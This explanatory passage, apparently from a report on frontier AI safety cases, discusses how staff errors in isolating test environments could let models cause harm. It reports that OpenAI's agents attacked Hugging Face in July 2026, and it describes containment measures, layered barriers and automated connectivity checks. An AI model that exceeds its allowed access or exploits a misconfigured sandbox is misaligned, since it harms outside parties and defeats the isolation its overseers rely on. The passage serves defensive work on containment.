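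### Staff who set up the tests

Safety cases for frontier AI rely heavily on tests. They assume that the staff or contractors who prepare each test will isolate it from real systems, or notice if they haven't. In July and August 2026, developers disclosed that this assumption had failed and some of their tests had run in misconfigured environments. The assumption is easy to overlook because the people preparing the tests are safety specialists, whose job is to find out what a model might do wrong.

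A few months earlier, Barrett and colleagues had described a very similar danger in their review of DeepMind's case. In their scenario, a safety researcher gives a test environment a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. The reviewers judged that a capable model could then cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness, though both would help. An employee's mistake could therefore open a way to severe harm even if DeepMind had correctly identified what Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked. The reviewers recommended expecting human error from the start.

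Better training would make such mistakes rarer, but a developer that runs thousands of tests will still have some. OpenAI made larger changes after July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It now trains its frontier models on groups of computers that are cut off from the internet, restricts each model's privileges and isolates the work from the underlying computer. It also monitors the models, because the incident showed that isolation alone wasn't enough.

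With several barriers, one person's mistake need not cause a breach. If staff misconfigure 1 test environment in 500, and the outer barrier fails in 1 case in 100 for unrelated reasons, both fail in only 1 test in 50,000. But if the same engineer sets up both from the same faulty template, the figure could be close to 1 in 500. A mistake in a barrier around the whole group of computers also affects every test inside it.

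A developer can also automate the simplest part of the job so that it doesn't depend on the engineer's memory. Before a test begins, a program can try to reach an outside address from the test environment and block the model from starting if the connection succeeds. Someone still has to write that program and keep it switched on when a deadline is close.
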